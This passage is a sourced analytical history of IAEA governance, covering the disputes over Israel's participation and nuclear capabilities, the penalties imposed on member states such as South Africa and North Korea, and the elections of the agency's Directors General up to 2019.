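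In December, Congress made further funding conditional on the Board certifying that Israel could participate fully in the agency. By then the State Department needed a way to return to the agency without a Board vote for Israel, and negotiators discussed a letter from the Director General, Hans Blix, on the Board's behalf. The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* quotes an ambassador from a developing country who doubted that the Board would support a formal vote, since half its members were developing states.

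By February 1983 the United States owed the IAEA $14.5 million. The agency had enough money to operate until November, but its staff expected cuts to inspections if the dispute continued. President Ronald Reagan ended the boycott in February, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983) reported.

American officials thought the walkout had worked, because attempts to exclude Israel from the International Telecommunication Union and the UN General Assembly failed that autumn. The 1983 editorial also says the walkout had a sobering effect, but expresses doubt that withholding dues was legal. Critics in Washington said the walkout had backfired, and an IAEA staff member complained that a protest against politics had produced "much more" politicking.

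The evidence supports the officials on the narrow question of Israel's seat. In the General Assembly, 43 members signed a letter of reservation about Israel's credentials instead of forcing a vote. According to the IAEA record, when Iran again proposed rejecting Israel's credentials at the 1983 General Conference, the United States again threatened to withdraw. But the walkout did not restore Israel's technical assistance, which was still suspended when the terms of the American return were being discussed.

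### The "Israeli nuclear capabilities" resolutions

As the Osirak dispute faded, the Arab states concentrated on Israel's own programme. In 1987 the General Conference adopted a resolution on "Israeli nuclear capabilities and threat" by 48 votes to 29, with 12 abstentions, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *IAEA General Conference Resolution on Israel's Nuclear Capability* (1987). It adopted another in 1991, but the Arab states did not get another passed until 2009.

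In 2009, after Western states tried and failed to adjourn the debate, the General Conference adopted a resolution on Israel's nuclear capabilities by 49 votes to 45, with 16 abstentions. Transcend's *UN Urges Israel to Allow Nuclear Inspection* (2009), a republished news report, describes the result as a surprise. In the text, published by the IAEA, members expressed concern about Israel's nuclear capabilities and called on it to join the NPT and accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. They also asked the Director General to work towards this and report back in a year. The resolution was not binding, but to comply, Israel would have had to give up any nuclear weapons, because it could join the NPT only as a state without them.

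The Arab states brought the proposal back four times and lost each time.

| Year | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | Adopted |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | Rejected |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | Rejected |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | Rejected |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | Rejected |

#### Why the votes changed

In 2010 the parties to the NPT had just agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States argued that singling out Israel would endanger both the conference and Israeli–Palestinian peace talks. According to Nurja and Crail's *IAEA Vote to Press Israel Falls Short*, the United States asked the sponsors to withdraw the draft and accept a one-year moratorium. The European Union supported the American argument. According to Space Daily, Washington also sent President Barack Obama's chief nuclear adviser to lobby Arab governments, but they refused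 to withdraw the draft.

Singapore and Thailand, which had voted yes in 2009, abstained in 2010, according to Daily Alert's (2010) summary of an AFP report. The yes side lost three votes overall and the no side gained six, so the resolution would have failed even if it had kept all 49 of its 2009 votes.

The Arab states did not submit the resolution in 2011 or 2012, hoping that this would make Israel more likely to attend the regional conference. The organizers postponed the conference in late 2012, when Israel was the only country that had not publicly committed to attend. The Arab states then submitted their resolution again and lost 51 to 43. Davenport cites a diplomat who said that about 30 European countries voted against it, along with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. China, Russia and South Africa voted with the Arab states.

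The sponsors kept between 43 and 46 votes after 2009, while the votes against them rose from 45 to 61. The Arab states therefore had stable support but could not expand it. The conference planned for 2012 can explain some of the change in the 2010 vote, but not the larger defeats after it was postponed.

The Arab states do not appear to have forced another vote on the resolution since 2015, although they still raise the subject. A separate Egyptian resolution, which calls for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, has been more successful. The General Conference adopted it in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). It would also require Israel to open all its facilities, but Israel's allies can tolerate it more easily because it addresses every country in the region.

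### Scrutiny of a member outside the NPT

Supporters of the "Israeli nuclear capabilities" resolution object that Israel has not accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, although its neighbours have and it receives the benefits of IAEA membership. Amr Moussa, then head of the Arab League, warned in 2010 that this could lead to a regional arms race. The Non-Aligned Movement backed the Arab request for a debate, and in the 2009 IAEA record it tied the wider aim of a Middle East without nuclear weapons to Resolution 487. That resolution also supports the Arab case because in it the Security Council asked Israel to accept IAEA safeguards.

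The Director General's 2010 report supports part of this argument. Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, confirmed that safeguarded items in Israel remained in peaceful use, but he could not determine the extent of the country's other nuclear activities. The Arab League called the report "devoid of any substance", but the agency had no right to inspect the rest of the programme.

Israel's defenders take that limit to mean that Israel has not breached a safeguards agreement by keeping facilities outside it. They also point out that IAEA members do not have to join the NPT. In 1981 the United Kingdom, speaking for the European Community, added that it was not the agency's job to enforce Security Council resolutions. Israel has also complained of selective treatment. In 2010 the head of its atomic energy commission accused the sponsors of diverting attention from Iran and Syria, "the real cases"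 of non-compliance. India and Pakistan are also outside the NPT and have tested nuclear weapons, but the Conference has no comparable resolution about them.

In 1981 India voted to condemn the Osirak attack but said that references to the NPT and full safeguards were irrelevant. Argentina, which had not joined the treaty either, made a similar reservation. The issue was awkward even for these critics of Israel because they did not want a case against it to become a precedent against themselves.

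The argument about the agency's mandate is convincing against a penalty but much weaker against a recommendation. The General Conference may discuss anything within the Statute, and asking a state to join a treaty is different from finding it in breach. The complaint about selectivity is stronger, since the same reasoning would justify annual resolutions on India and Pakistan. The Arab states can answer that the Security Council made its 1981 request to Israel alone, but that explains only part of the difference in treatment.

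### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

After the Osirak attack, many governments wanted a general rule against attacking nuclear sites. In 1985 the IAEA General Conference declared that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. This contradicted the United States' 1982 argument that Israel had broken no article of the Statute. The UN General Assembly also condemned all such attacks, and in *Resolution 40/6* it asked the IAEA to consider further measures to make Israel promise not to repeat them.

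Grossi cited the Conference's declaration when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Board had condemned Israel over Osirak in 1981, but it did not condemn the Israeli and US attacks of June 2025 or those in the war that began in February 2026. Its resolutions concerned Iran's obligations, including one adopted before the 2025 attacks that found Iran in non-compliance.

In September 2025, Iran submitted a draft resolution to the General Conference with China, Russia and three other states. The draft condemned the June attacks and stated that countries must not attack or threaten nuclear sites under safeguards. The United States lobbied against it and reportedly warned that it might reduce its funding if the agency restricted Israel's rights. Iran withdrew the draft before a vote and said it would return to the subject in 2026.

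At the 2026 session Iran asked for a "zero-tolerance policy" on attacks on nuclear facilities, according to PressTV's *Iran calls for 'zero-tolerance' policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026). It also called for suspending US membership, RIA Novosti reported. Neither demand appears to have reached a vote. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in a message to the opening session that these attacks were increasing, but also called for full cooperation in verifying Iran's programme, according to Global Issues.

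### Why the response was different

The two countries' safeguards records explain part of the difference. In 1981 the Director General could tell the Board that Iraq had met its obligations. In 2025 Israel attacked the day after the Board found Iran in breach, so condemning the attack would have meant defending a state that the governors had just censured. Inspectors found a secret Iraqi weapons programme ten years after the 1981 attack, which makes the contrast less clear, but the governors in 1981 had to act on what they knew.

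A state's breach does not make an attack on its safeguarded sites lawful. In 1981 India said the Osirak attack would have been just as wrong if Iraq had accepted no safeguards. The attacks on Iran damaged inspections more than the Osirak attack did, since the agency could no longer verify enriched uranium it had previously monitored. In September 2026 China called the attacks on Iran the root cause of the country's failure to cooperate, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026).

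Political alignments probably mattered more than the legal differences. The United States opposed the Board's condemnation in 1981 too, but only Canada voted with it. Every Western European member except Sweden and Switzerland voted to condemn Israel. In 2025 and 2026, France, Germany and the United Kingdom sponsored resolutions against Iran with the United States. The Arab states also campaigned for Iraq, while Iran had no regional group of comparable size to campaign for it.

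Developing countries on the Board could in principle have passed a resolution condemning the attacks with support from only Russia and China, but at least eight of them voted in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council. Some of these eight or more countries may also have opposed the attacks, but they were unlikely to support a resolution that took Iran's side.

The United States also had more at stake in 2025 than in 1981, because its own forces had taken part in the attacks. It could accept a Security Council condemnation of Israel in 1981, but in 2025 it could veto any resolution that condemned the United States. It had no veto at the IAEA, but after the 1982 walkout other members had reason to take a US threat to withhold funding seriously.

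## Excluding or penalizing a member state

The IAEA has no power to expel a member. The UN Charter provides for expulsion, but the IAEA Statute only lets governments take away a member's vote, assistance, seat or rights. A member can leave at any time by giving written notice, although it still owes its dues for that year.

### The available penalties

The table lists the penalties from mildest to most severe.

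| Penalty | Who decides | Majority | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of vote | Automatic, but the General Conference can waive it | None | Arrears equal to at least two years' contributions |
| Cut in assistance | Board | Simple | Failure to correct non-compliance within a reasonable time |
| Loss of a designated seat | Board | Simple | Other states are more advanced in nuclear technology |
| Rejected credentials | General Conference | Simple | Formally, a fault in the delegation's papers |
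| Suspension of rights | General Conference, if the Board recommends it | Two-thirds in the Conference, simple on the Board | Persistent violation of the Statute or of an agreement made under it |

Losing the vote for unpaid contributions is the only routine penalty. It kept one governor from voting on Iran in September 2026. Members that could not pay for reasons beyond their control can ask for their vote back, and the IAEA's *GC documents archives* lists such requests among the business of the 1987 General Conference.

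Because suspension has the strictest test, a state's opponents may challenge its credentials instead, as Israel's did in 1982.

The General Conference has never used Article XIX to suspend a member for violations, not even one of the six states that the Board has reported to the Security Council. Israel and South Africa came closest, but the Board had not found either in breach of a safeguards agreement.

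### China's representation in 1971

Until 1971 the government in Taiwan represented China at the IAEA. The Soviet Union, its allies and many non-aligned states pressed the General Conference to reject the Taiwan government's credentials, and Fischer writes that the issue came up at every session. On 25 October 1971 the UN General Assembly recognized the People's Republic as China's only representative and expelled Taiwan's delegates. The Assembly could expel them only from the UN itself, so its decision was only a recommendation to other agencies. The IAEA Board followed the recommendation on 9 December, without using Article XIX or waiting for the next General Conference.

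The Board had formally decided only which government could represent China, but in practice nobody represented it for twelve years, because Beijing did not respond until September 1983. Beijing then applied as a new member and joined on 1 January 1984.

Inspections can continue after a government loses its place in the agency. The IAEA stopped its technical projects in Taiwan in 1972 but, with Beijing's tacit consent, continued to inspect all nuclear material on the island. But Taiwan relied on nuclear supplies from the United States, which required safeguards, so the case is a poor guide to states without such a supplier. The dispute was also about who represented China, so the case doesn't show what happens when a state is punished for breaking nuclear rules.

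### South Africa loses its seat and its credentials

South Africa had held a designated seat on the Board since 1957. In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to reconsider that seat. Its resolution, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), condemned apartheid and noted that South Africa did not cooperate with the rest of Africa on peaceful nuclear energy. One delegate complained that the seat gave apartheid "an air of respectability", according to the IAEA record of the debate.

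In June 1977 the Board's Chair nominated Egypt as the African state most advanced in nuclear technology, and the Board agreed by 19 votes to 13, with one abstention. Fischer calls Egypt's nuclear programme very modest and notes that it produced no uranium, while South Africa was a major uranium exporter. The Board had stretched the Statute's technical test to remove South Africa, whose government most members found intolerable. The vote would have failed if designations had required a two-thirds majority.

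South Africa's opponents also challenged its credentials at the 1977 General Conference. According to an IAEA report on the dispute, the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany and Japan answered that delegates should check only whether its papers were in order. South Africa kept its place that year, but Nigeria renewed the challenge at the Conference in New Delhi in December 1979.

The Director General, Sigvard Eklund, told delegates that inspectors were already working at South Africa's only operating reactor and that he still hoped the country would join the NPT. Pakistan replied that treating South Africa differently to preserve its obligations as a member would be giving in to blackmail. Finland condemned apartheid but objected that rejecting South Africa's credentials was the same as suspending it, which was allowed only under Article XIX.

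The Conference rejected the credentials by 49 votes to 24, with nine abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980). That vote would have just met the two-thirds requirement for a suspension. Finland's objection was still sound, because a suspension would also have needed a recommendation from the Board and evidence of persistent violations.

The Board had treated India very differently after its nuclear explosion in May 1974. India had used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. When Pakistan raised the matter at the Board, every governor who spoke except India's expressed concern, but nobody suggested condemning the test. India said it had broken no agreement, but Canada disagreed.

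According to Mayhew's list, India and South Africa both held designated seats on the Board in 1973. India kept its seat after its 1974 nuclear explosion, while South Africa lost its seat in 1977, two years before it began building nuclear weapons. These penalties depended more on a government's political isolation than on its nuclear conduct. The South African votes therefore show that members can exclude a government they widely condemn, but not that they will exclude a state for breaking safeguards.

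### The attempt to suspend South Africa

In 1985 the General Conference called on members to end all nuclear cooperation with South Africa. The Los Angeles Times' *World Atom Agency Asks End to Nuclear Ties With S. Africa* reports that the vote was 88 to none, with 19 countries abstaining, including the United States and Britain. African states then sought a full suspension.

In June 1987 the Board decided that it could recommend suspension by a simple majority, and then did so by 22 votes to 12, with one abstention. The recommendation would have failed by one vote if it had needed two-thirds of the 34 votes cast.

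In its resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Implementation of the Declaration on the Denuclearization of Africa* (1987), the Board argued that the agency's work rests on the principles of the UN and that South Africa had persistently violated the Statute by disregarding them. It did not accuse South Africa of breaking a safeguards agreement.

The United States answered that members could not read the UN Charter into the Statute in this way. South Africa said it had kept its agreements and that the agency had no right to demand inspection of its other plants. The Statute gives the Board's argument some support, since a state applying for membership must be willing to act in accordance with the Charter. But if any breach of the Charter counts as a violation of the Statute, a majority could try to suspend a member over disputes unrelated to nuclear energy.

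On 21 September 1987, as the General Conference opened, South Africa's president offered to negotiate with the nuclear powers about joining the NPT. He said the nature of the talks would depend on the Conference's outcome. India thought these "so-called 'new developments'" had changed little, and Syria did not consider the offer serious. The African states nevertheless agreed to delay the decision for a year.

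The Conference approved the delay by 60 votes to 28, with four abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Second Plenary Meeting* (1988). Western states voted against it because they did not want the recommendation on the next year's agenda. Sixty votes would have met the two-thirds majority needed for suspension, but not all 60 states were ready to vote for it. Peru, for example, voted for the delay but said that suspension would not solve the real problem.

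The Conference postponed the decision again in 1988 (IAEA, 1988), 1989 and 1990. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991.

### Cutting assistance to Iran and North Korea

In December 2006 the UN Security Council restricted the IAEA's technical assistance to Iran, mainly to projects in food, farming, medicine and safety. In response, the Board agreed without a vote in March 2007 to halt or limit 22 of the 55 projects involving Iran. Consensus was easier to reach than it would be now because Russia and China had already supported the restrictions in the Council.

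Iran continued to expand its enrichment programme. The agency had not been helping with enrichment, so withdrawing its projects could not directly slow that work. The Security Council imposed other sanctions at the same time, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the Board's cut.

After North Korea obstructed inspections, the Board imposed a similar penalty on 10 June 1994, suspending all assistance except medical projects. Three days later North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the IAEA. Cambodia, Honduras and Nicaragua have also left, but they later rejoined.

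The agency held that North Korea's safeguards agreement still applied, because North Korea had signed it as a party to the NPT. That October the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the country's nuclear programme, mainly in return for two power reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

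The timing suggests that the cut in assistance triggered North Korea's exit from the IAEA, but North Korea might have left even after a milder response, because the Board had already reported it to the Security Council and the United States was seeking sanctions. Inspections continued for eight more years under the deal with the United States, but the agency had no projects, voting rights or Board seat left to take away.

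### Why Russia kept its seat

Russia has lost several elections in international bodies since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That October it won 80 votes for the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, six fewer than it needed, and it failed again in 2025. In November 2023 it lost its seat on the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which, like the IAEA, carries out inspections. Russia has kept its designated seat on the IAEA Board throughout.

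The designation procedure is part of the explanation. The International Civil Aviation Organization also reserves council seats for leading states, but all its members elect those states by secret ballot. At the IAEA, Russia needs only the approval of the outgoing Board, which usually accepts the Chair's list without a vote. A government that wants to remove Russia has to object openly and find a majority among the 35 governors, one of whom represents Russia.

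The Statute's technical test also favours Russia, which builds reactors and enriches uranium for export. To drop Russia, the Board would have to find ten states more advanced than it. If none of those ten were in Eastern Europe, the Board would also have to designate a state other than Russia as the most advanced in that area.

The South African case shows that these obstacles can be overcome. In 1977 the Board made an equally implausible claim about Egypt, and it needed only a simple majority to do so. In March 2022, 26 Board members voted to criticize Russia's actions in Ukraine, so a majority was willing to oppose Russia on at least some questions.

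Yet no government appears to have forced a vote on Russia's designation between 2022 and 2026. When the European Union objected in June 2026, it accepted that the decision followed Article VI. By then an attempt to remove Russia had little chance of succeeding, since the United States had opposed even a mild resolution on Ukraine's power grid that March.

Other designated members may also prefer not to make seats depend on a government's conduct. Iran, for example, has already called for the United States to be suspended. Governors may worry about losing Russian cooperation at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupy. The procedure protected Russia from a ballot of the whole membership, but it also mattered that Russia's opponents did not build a majority for removal or even seek a vote. Russia's defeats elsewhere do not show whether it would have lost an election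 at the IAEA.

### Exclusion or continued access

Supporters of exclusion argue that a government should not enjoy the benefits of an organization whose principles it rejects. Venezuela said in 1987 that a state which had written racism into its constitution could not expect the ordinary protection of universal membership. *Clash over S.A. at atomic agency talks*, a press report, quotes Nigeria's oil minister calling the distinction between technical and political matters artificial and self-serving. Also, if members never impose a penalty, other governments may conclude that they can ignore the rules.

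Opponents reply that the agency loses information and influence when it excludes a member. The United Kingdom said that South Africa would be even less likely to accept full safeguards if the agency excluded it. Costa Rica warned about losing track of South Africa's uranium exports. Opponents also argued during the 1986 debate that suspension would make it harder to persuade South Africa to adopt safety measures after the Chernobyl accident, according to an IAEA record.

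Cuba answered that a suspended member would still be bound by its obligations. That is legally correct, but the member may stop cooperating. South Africa had proposed a safeguards agreement for one of its enrichment plants, on the condition that it could cancel the agreement if it lost any rights of IAEA membership. The Director General told South Africa that the Board was unlikely to accept this condition. South Africa was using inspections to bargain over its place in the agency, much as Western governments had feared.

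Keeping South Africa on the Board had not secured full inspections either. It began producing enriched uranium in the mid-1970s, while still a Board member, at a plant outside safeguards. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear weapons since 1979 and then dismantled them. The programme started before the exclusions and continued after them.

The threat of suspension may have had more effect than the penalties already in force. Between the Board's recommendation in June 1987 and the General Conference that September, South Africa ratified two nuclear safety conventions, placed a laboratory under safeguards and offered talks on the NPT. South Africa explicitly linked the offer to the Conference, which is good evidence that the threat influenced the offer's timing.

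It is much weaker evidence that the threat caused disarmament. De Klerk emphasized that the country's security had improved, partly because Cuban troops were leaving Angola. Apartheid was also ending, and the agency's records cannot show how much of the decision was due to its influence rather than to these larger changes.

After disarming, South Africa gave inspectors more access and records than its safeguards agreement required. It regained its Board seat in 1995 with Egypt's agreement and took the chair in 2016 for the first time since 1959, according to SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016). Because the Conference had never suspended South Africa and the Board reviews designated seats every year, South Africa could return to the Board without a formal decision to lift a penalty. North Korea, by contrast, would have to apply for membership again.

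## Electing the Director General

The Board of Governors appoints the Director General for a four-year term, and the General Conference must approve the choice. The Statute does not limit the number of terms, and only six people have held the post. William Sterling Cole of the United States served from 1957 to 1961. Two Swedes, Sigvard Eklund and Hans Blix, then held it for 36 years between them. Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt followed in 1997, Yukiya Amano of Japan in 2009 and Rafael Grossi of Argentina in 2019.

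### From nomination to appointment

The normal timetable, which the Board approved in June 1991, takes about a year. The IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) sets out the steps. In September of the year before a term ends, the Board has its Chair write to all members. The letter states when the term expires, when nominations are due, and whether the current Director General is available for another term. If so, he or she automatically counts as a candidate. Early the next year the Chair circulates the nominations and begins informal talks. The Board aims to decide in June, so that the General Conference can approve the appointment in September.

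Rauf (2019), in *The IAEA*, describes the more detailed rules that the Board adopted for the 2019 election, based on its practice in 1997. Any member state could nominate a candidate, including a citizen of another country. The Board could invite the candidates to speak at an open meeting and answer questions. It could also hold as many straw polls as it liked to see whether the governors were close to agreement. If they were not, they moved to secret ballots in closed session:

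1. With three or more candidates, whoever came last in each round dropped out.
2. The last two candidates then faced each other in up to three rounds.
3. If neither won two-thirds, another ballot identified the "leading candidate" by simple majority.
4. The governors voted yes, no or abstain on the leading candidate and, if that candidate failed, on the other one.
5. If both failed, the Board discarded the whole list and called for new nominations. The same people could stand again.

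If a candidate reached two-thirds of the vote at any point, the Board went straight to an open meeting, where it would normally appoint that candidate by acclamation. The General Conference then votes on the appointment by simple majority.

Mining Weekly's *The secretive election of the world's top nuclear peacekeeper* describes how the 35 ambassadors enter a sealed room and put paper slips into a wooden box, one at a time, while two lawyers watch. Only the totals are released, so most accounts of who voted for whom rely on diplomats' guesses.

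### How many votes a candidate needs

The Statute would allow the Board to choose a Director General by simple majority, but the Board's own rules require a two-thirds majority. The number of votes needed depends on how many governors abstain.

| Governors casting a valid vote | Votes needed to win | Opposing votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 24 | 12 |
| 34 | 23 | 12 |
| 33 | 22 | 12 |
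| 32 | 22 | 11 |

Twelve opponents, just over a third of the Board, can be sure of blocking a candidate only if all of them vote. If one of them abstains and the other 23 governors vote yes, the candidate wins by 23 to 11. When two candidates compete, a vote for one has the same effect as a vote against the other.

### Cole in 1957 and Eklund in 1961

Cole took office without open opposition, but he was not the first choice of several governments. The Soviet delegate told the General Conference in 1961 that the Soviet Union, France, India and the United States had all agreed on Harry Brynielsson, a Swedish scientist, before Washington changed its mind at the last moment and proposed Cole. Poland's delegate gave a similar account and said his country had given way because it wanted a unanimous appointment. Both were attacking the United States at the time, which is a reason for some caution.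 But the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1961) shows that Brynielsson himself had just spoken for Sweden in the same debate when the Soviet delegate made his claim.

By then the members were disputing who should succeed Cole. Indonesia had nominated Sudjarwo, an Indonesian, in November 1960, and the Soviet Union and India soon promised their support. Canada, the United States and others thought Sudjarwo underqualified and backed Eklund, who had directed research at Sweden's atomic energy company. According to the Soviet delegate, eight of the Board's 23 members voted for Sudjarwo. In June 1961 the Board appointed Eklund by 17 votes to 3, with three abstentions, as Canada's delegate recalled in the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1961).

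At least two of Sudjarwo's eight supporters must therefore have switched to Eklund. If all eight had voted no, the vote would have been 15 to 8, one short of two-thirds.

Eleven countries then asked the General Conference to put off the appointment. Tunisia and Burma, two of the sponsors, praised Eklund's character and objected only that a major nuclear power and many developing countries had not accepted him. The Soviet Union went much further, calling Eklund a representative of NATO, although Sweden was neutral, and reading out a letter that accused him of passing on a Swedish invention. It also wanted to replace the Director General with a group drawn equally from Western, socialist and neutral states. Canada answered that the head of an international body did not represent any bloc, and that it would not accept a veto on a qualified candidate just because he came from a developed European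 country.

The Conference approved Eklund by 46 votes to 16, with six abstentions, the IAEA reported. When he took the oath three days later, the Soviet delegate walked out in protest, according to a United Nations film catalogue card (2020).

Poland had warned that the agency was bound to disintegrate unless its chief was appointed unanimously. Instead, Eklund stayed for 20 years, and the IAEA's *In Memoriam* notes that he was reappointed four times. The election had been bitter, but even governments that had fought it eventually found him acceptable.

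### The campaign for a turn

When Blix succeeded Eklund in 1981, the General Conference asked the Board to give particular consideration to candidates from developing countries the next time the post fell vacant. It made the same request in 1985 and 1989, but the Board kept reappointing Blix.

In February 1991 the Philippines complained to the Board that every Director General so far had come from one of two rich Western countries. It wanted a limit of two consecutive terms and proper rules for nominations and ballots. France refused to support any limit on terms, and Poland saw no reason for one. Some developing countries were also wary. Nigeria's governor hoped that a competent Nigerian might one day get the job, but thought rigid rules were undesirable. The Philippines got only the timetable described above, but this gave every government notice of a vacancy and time to nominate someone.

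The Philippine governor had predicted that without a policy on rotation, nobody from outside the Western group could hope to lead the agency. This proved wrong in 1997, when the Board appointed ElBaradei, who came from outside that group, without having adopted rotation or a term limit.

In 2005 the United States tried to prevent ElBaradei from serving a third term. He had publicly doubted its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion. An incumbent needed two-thirds of the vote, like any other candidate, and the IAEA (2005) explained that the nomination process would begin again if no candidate reached that threshold, so twelve governors could have forced a new search. But no rival came forward, the United States dropped its objections that June, and the Board reappointed ElBaradei. Rauf, who worked for ElBaradei, calls the episode political manoeuvring because members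 were not discussing term limits at the time.

Governments were discussing term limits by March 2009, and several had changed sides since 1991. The European Union, the United States and their allies now wanted a two-term limit. The Non-Aligned Movement would consider one only alongside other reforms, such as a wider distribution of senior posts. Russia opposed it outright and told the Board, "Don't fix it if it is not broken." Governments seem to have judged the rule partly by whom it would have removed. In 1991 it would have restricted a Swede, and in 2009 the long-serving incumbent was an Egyptian whom many developing countries admired.

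In 2012, the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which audits the management of UN bodies, recommended a term limit for the Director General, but the Board never adopted one. Amano had promised in his campaign to serve only two terms, but he began a third in 2017 and the Board did not object.

### Amano and Minty in 2009

ElBaradei did not seek a fourth term. Japan nominated its governor on the Board, Amano, and South Africa nominated its governor, Abdul Samad Minty. Amano's supporters wanted an early election and Minty's wanted to wait until June, so the Chair, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, settled on 26–27 March, which left time to look for new candidates if neither candidate won.

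Amano led through six rounds over two days but could not reach a two-thirds majority. Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head* reports that he needed 24 votes and received 23 in one round and 22 in a later one. The Board then discarded both names. PBS (2009) reported that Feroukhi was expected to give governments four weeks to propose candidates, who might bridge the divide between rich and poor countries.

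Amano and Minty stood again, and three Europeans joined them: Luis Echávarri of Spain, Ernest Petrič of Slovenia and Jean-Pol Poncelet of Belgium. Few governors took this chance to choose a compromise candidate. In a straw poll on 9 June, Amano got 20 votes, Minty 11, Echávarri four and the other two none, according to the IAEA (2009).

Petrič and Poncelet withdrew. On 2 July Amano won with 23 votes (Modern Ghana, *Japanese official chosen to head UN atomic watchdog*). Minty was the other candidate in the final round, and the Board was to make the formal appointment the next day (Nuclear Engineering International, 2009).

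Amano won in July with 23 votes, which had not been enough in March, only because at least one governor did not cast a valid vote. That cut the number required from 24 to 23. Minty had at most 11 votes in the final round, the same number as in the June straw poll. The deadlock therefore ended after 14 weeks without a compromise candidate or a large shift towards Amano, because one government that was unwilling to vote for him stopped voting against him.

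### What the leaked cables show about Amano's backers

On 6 March 2009 the US mission in Vienna sent Washington a secret report, later leaked, on the campaign. According to the report, *IAEA/March Board* (US Mission UNVIE, 2009), Amano presented himself to the Board as a good manager, while Minty was more visionary and more inclined to give the Director General a "political" role. But Minty had been careful on this point, saying that the agency's political role came from its duty to report to the Security Council and should be neither overemphasized nor ignored.

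The American diplomats were counting votes for Amano and thought he was close to two-thirds. They listed Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China as possibly undecided, with rumours that Russia and China leaned towards Minty. They welcomed his interest in new sources of money. They did not think either candidate's speech had changed any minds, but the hearing did show what some other governments cared about. Iran asked Amano why he had mentioned Iran and North Korea together, and Egypt asked how the candidates would handle a Board that it said was divided on every issue.

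A second, more embarrassing cable became public in November 2010. In it, an American diplomat summarized a 2009 conversation in which Amano reportedly said he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran.

The cables are good evidence that the United States wanted a Director General who would run the agency well, stay out of politics as Washington understood it, and side with Washington on Iran. They are weaker evidence of Amano's own views. The second cable is an American's summary, not a transcript, and a new chief had obvious reasons to reassure the agency's largest contributor. He may have reassured other governments too, in conversations that never leaked. The cables also don't show why other governments voted for him. The estimates of undecided votes were partly gossip and were made three weeks before the ballot.

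### Grossi and Feruta in 2019

After Amano died in office in July 2019, the Board shortened the usual timetable to a few months. Russia's mission stressed that this should not become a precedent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog seeks fast choice of new head*.

Four candidates ran. Grossi was Argentina's ambassador to the agency. Cornel Feruta of Romania had been Amano's close aide and was acting Director General. The other two were Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso and Marta Žiaková of Slovakia. The IAEA recorded no votes for Žiaková in an October straw poll, and she did not take part in the formal ballots.

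| Ballot in October 2019 | Grossi | Feruta | Zerbo | Needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw poll | 15 | 14 | 4 | |
| First ballot | 15 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Second ballot | 16 | 17 | Eliminated | 22 |
| Third ballot | 20 | 14 | | 23 |
| Fourth ballot | 24 | 10 | | 23 |

The first two ballots took place on the same day, and Feruta moved ahead once Zerbo was out (IAEA, 2019). When the Board resumed voting, Grossi had a clear lead but was three votes short, according to a second IAEA notice (2019). He won the next day with 24 votes, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general*. Diplomats quoted in Eghtesad Online's *Argentina's Grossi to Head IAEA* said Feruta received ten votes, with one abstention.

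Over the three rounds between the two men, Grossi gained eight votes and Feruta lost seven. If the Board followed the procedure Rauf describes, the third round was the last the rules would have allowed before the separate yes-or-no votes. The public record does not show who switched or what persuaded them. Some governors may have concluded that Grossi would win and preferred to be on good terms with him.

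The Board reappointed Grossi in 2023, and he faced no rival.

### What has divided the voters

In 1961 the Soviet Union was resisting Western control of the agency, while many Asian and African governments wanted one of their own in charge. The Soviet delegate presented the two aims as a single cause, but Argentina, which described itself as a developing country, supported Eklund.

The 2009 contest came closest to a simple division between North and South. PBS reported that Western governments generally endorsed Amano. IDSA, an Indian research institute, notes that many saw him as the developed world's candidate and that India at first supported Minty. Yet the split cannot have been complete. Western states and their close partners have held 15 or 16 seats on recent Boards, and if the numbers were similar in 2009, Amano needed at least seven votes from elsewhere.

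Nuclear weapons explain less of the vote. Neither Japan nor South Africa had any, and both candidates spoke in favour of disarmament. If the American reports were right, the nuclear powers disagreed, with Russia and China leaning away from the candidate the United States wanted.

The candidates' likely approach to Iran probably mattered more, at least to the governments most involved in the dispute. Iran's questions at the hearing and Amano's reported assurances to the Americans both suggest this. But the dispute is hard to separate from the North–South division because many of the same governments opposed each other on both, and nobody can check either explanation against a list of votes.

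The 2019 result fits none of these patterns neatly. The final choice was between a European and a Latin American, and Zerbo, the only African candidate, never got more than five votes. Developing countries must have divided their support well before the last round.

### Has the two-thirds rule worked?

Supporters of a high threshold can cite the 2019 election. Under a simple majority, Feruta would have won the second ballot by 17 to 16 and taken office even though almost half the Board preferred someone else. Because the Board had to keep voting, it ended up with a Director General supported by more than two-thirds of its members.

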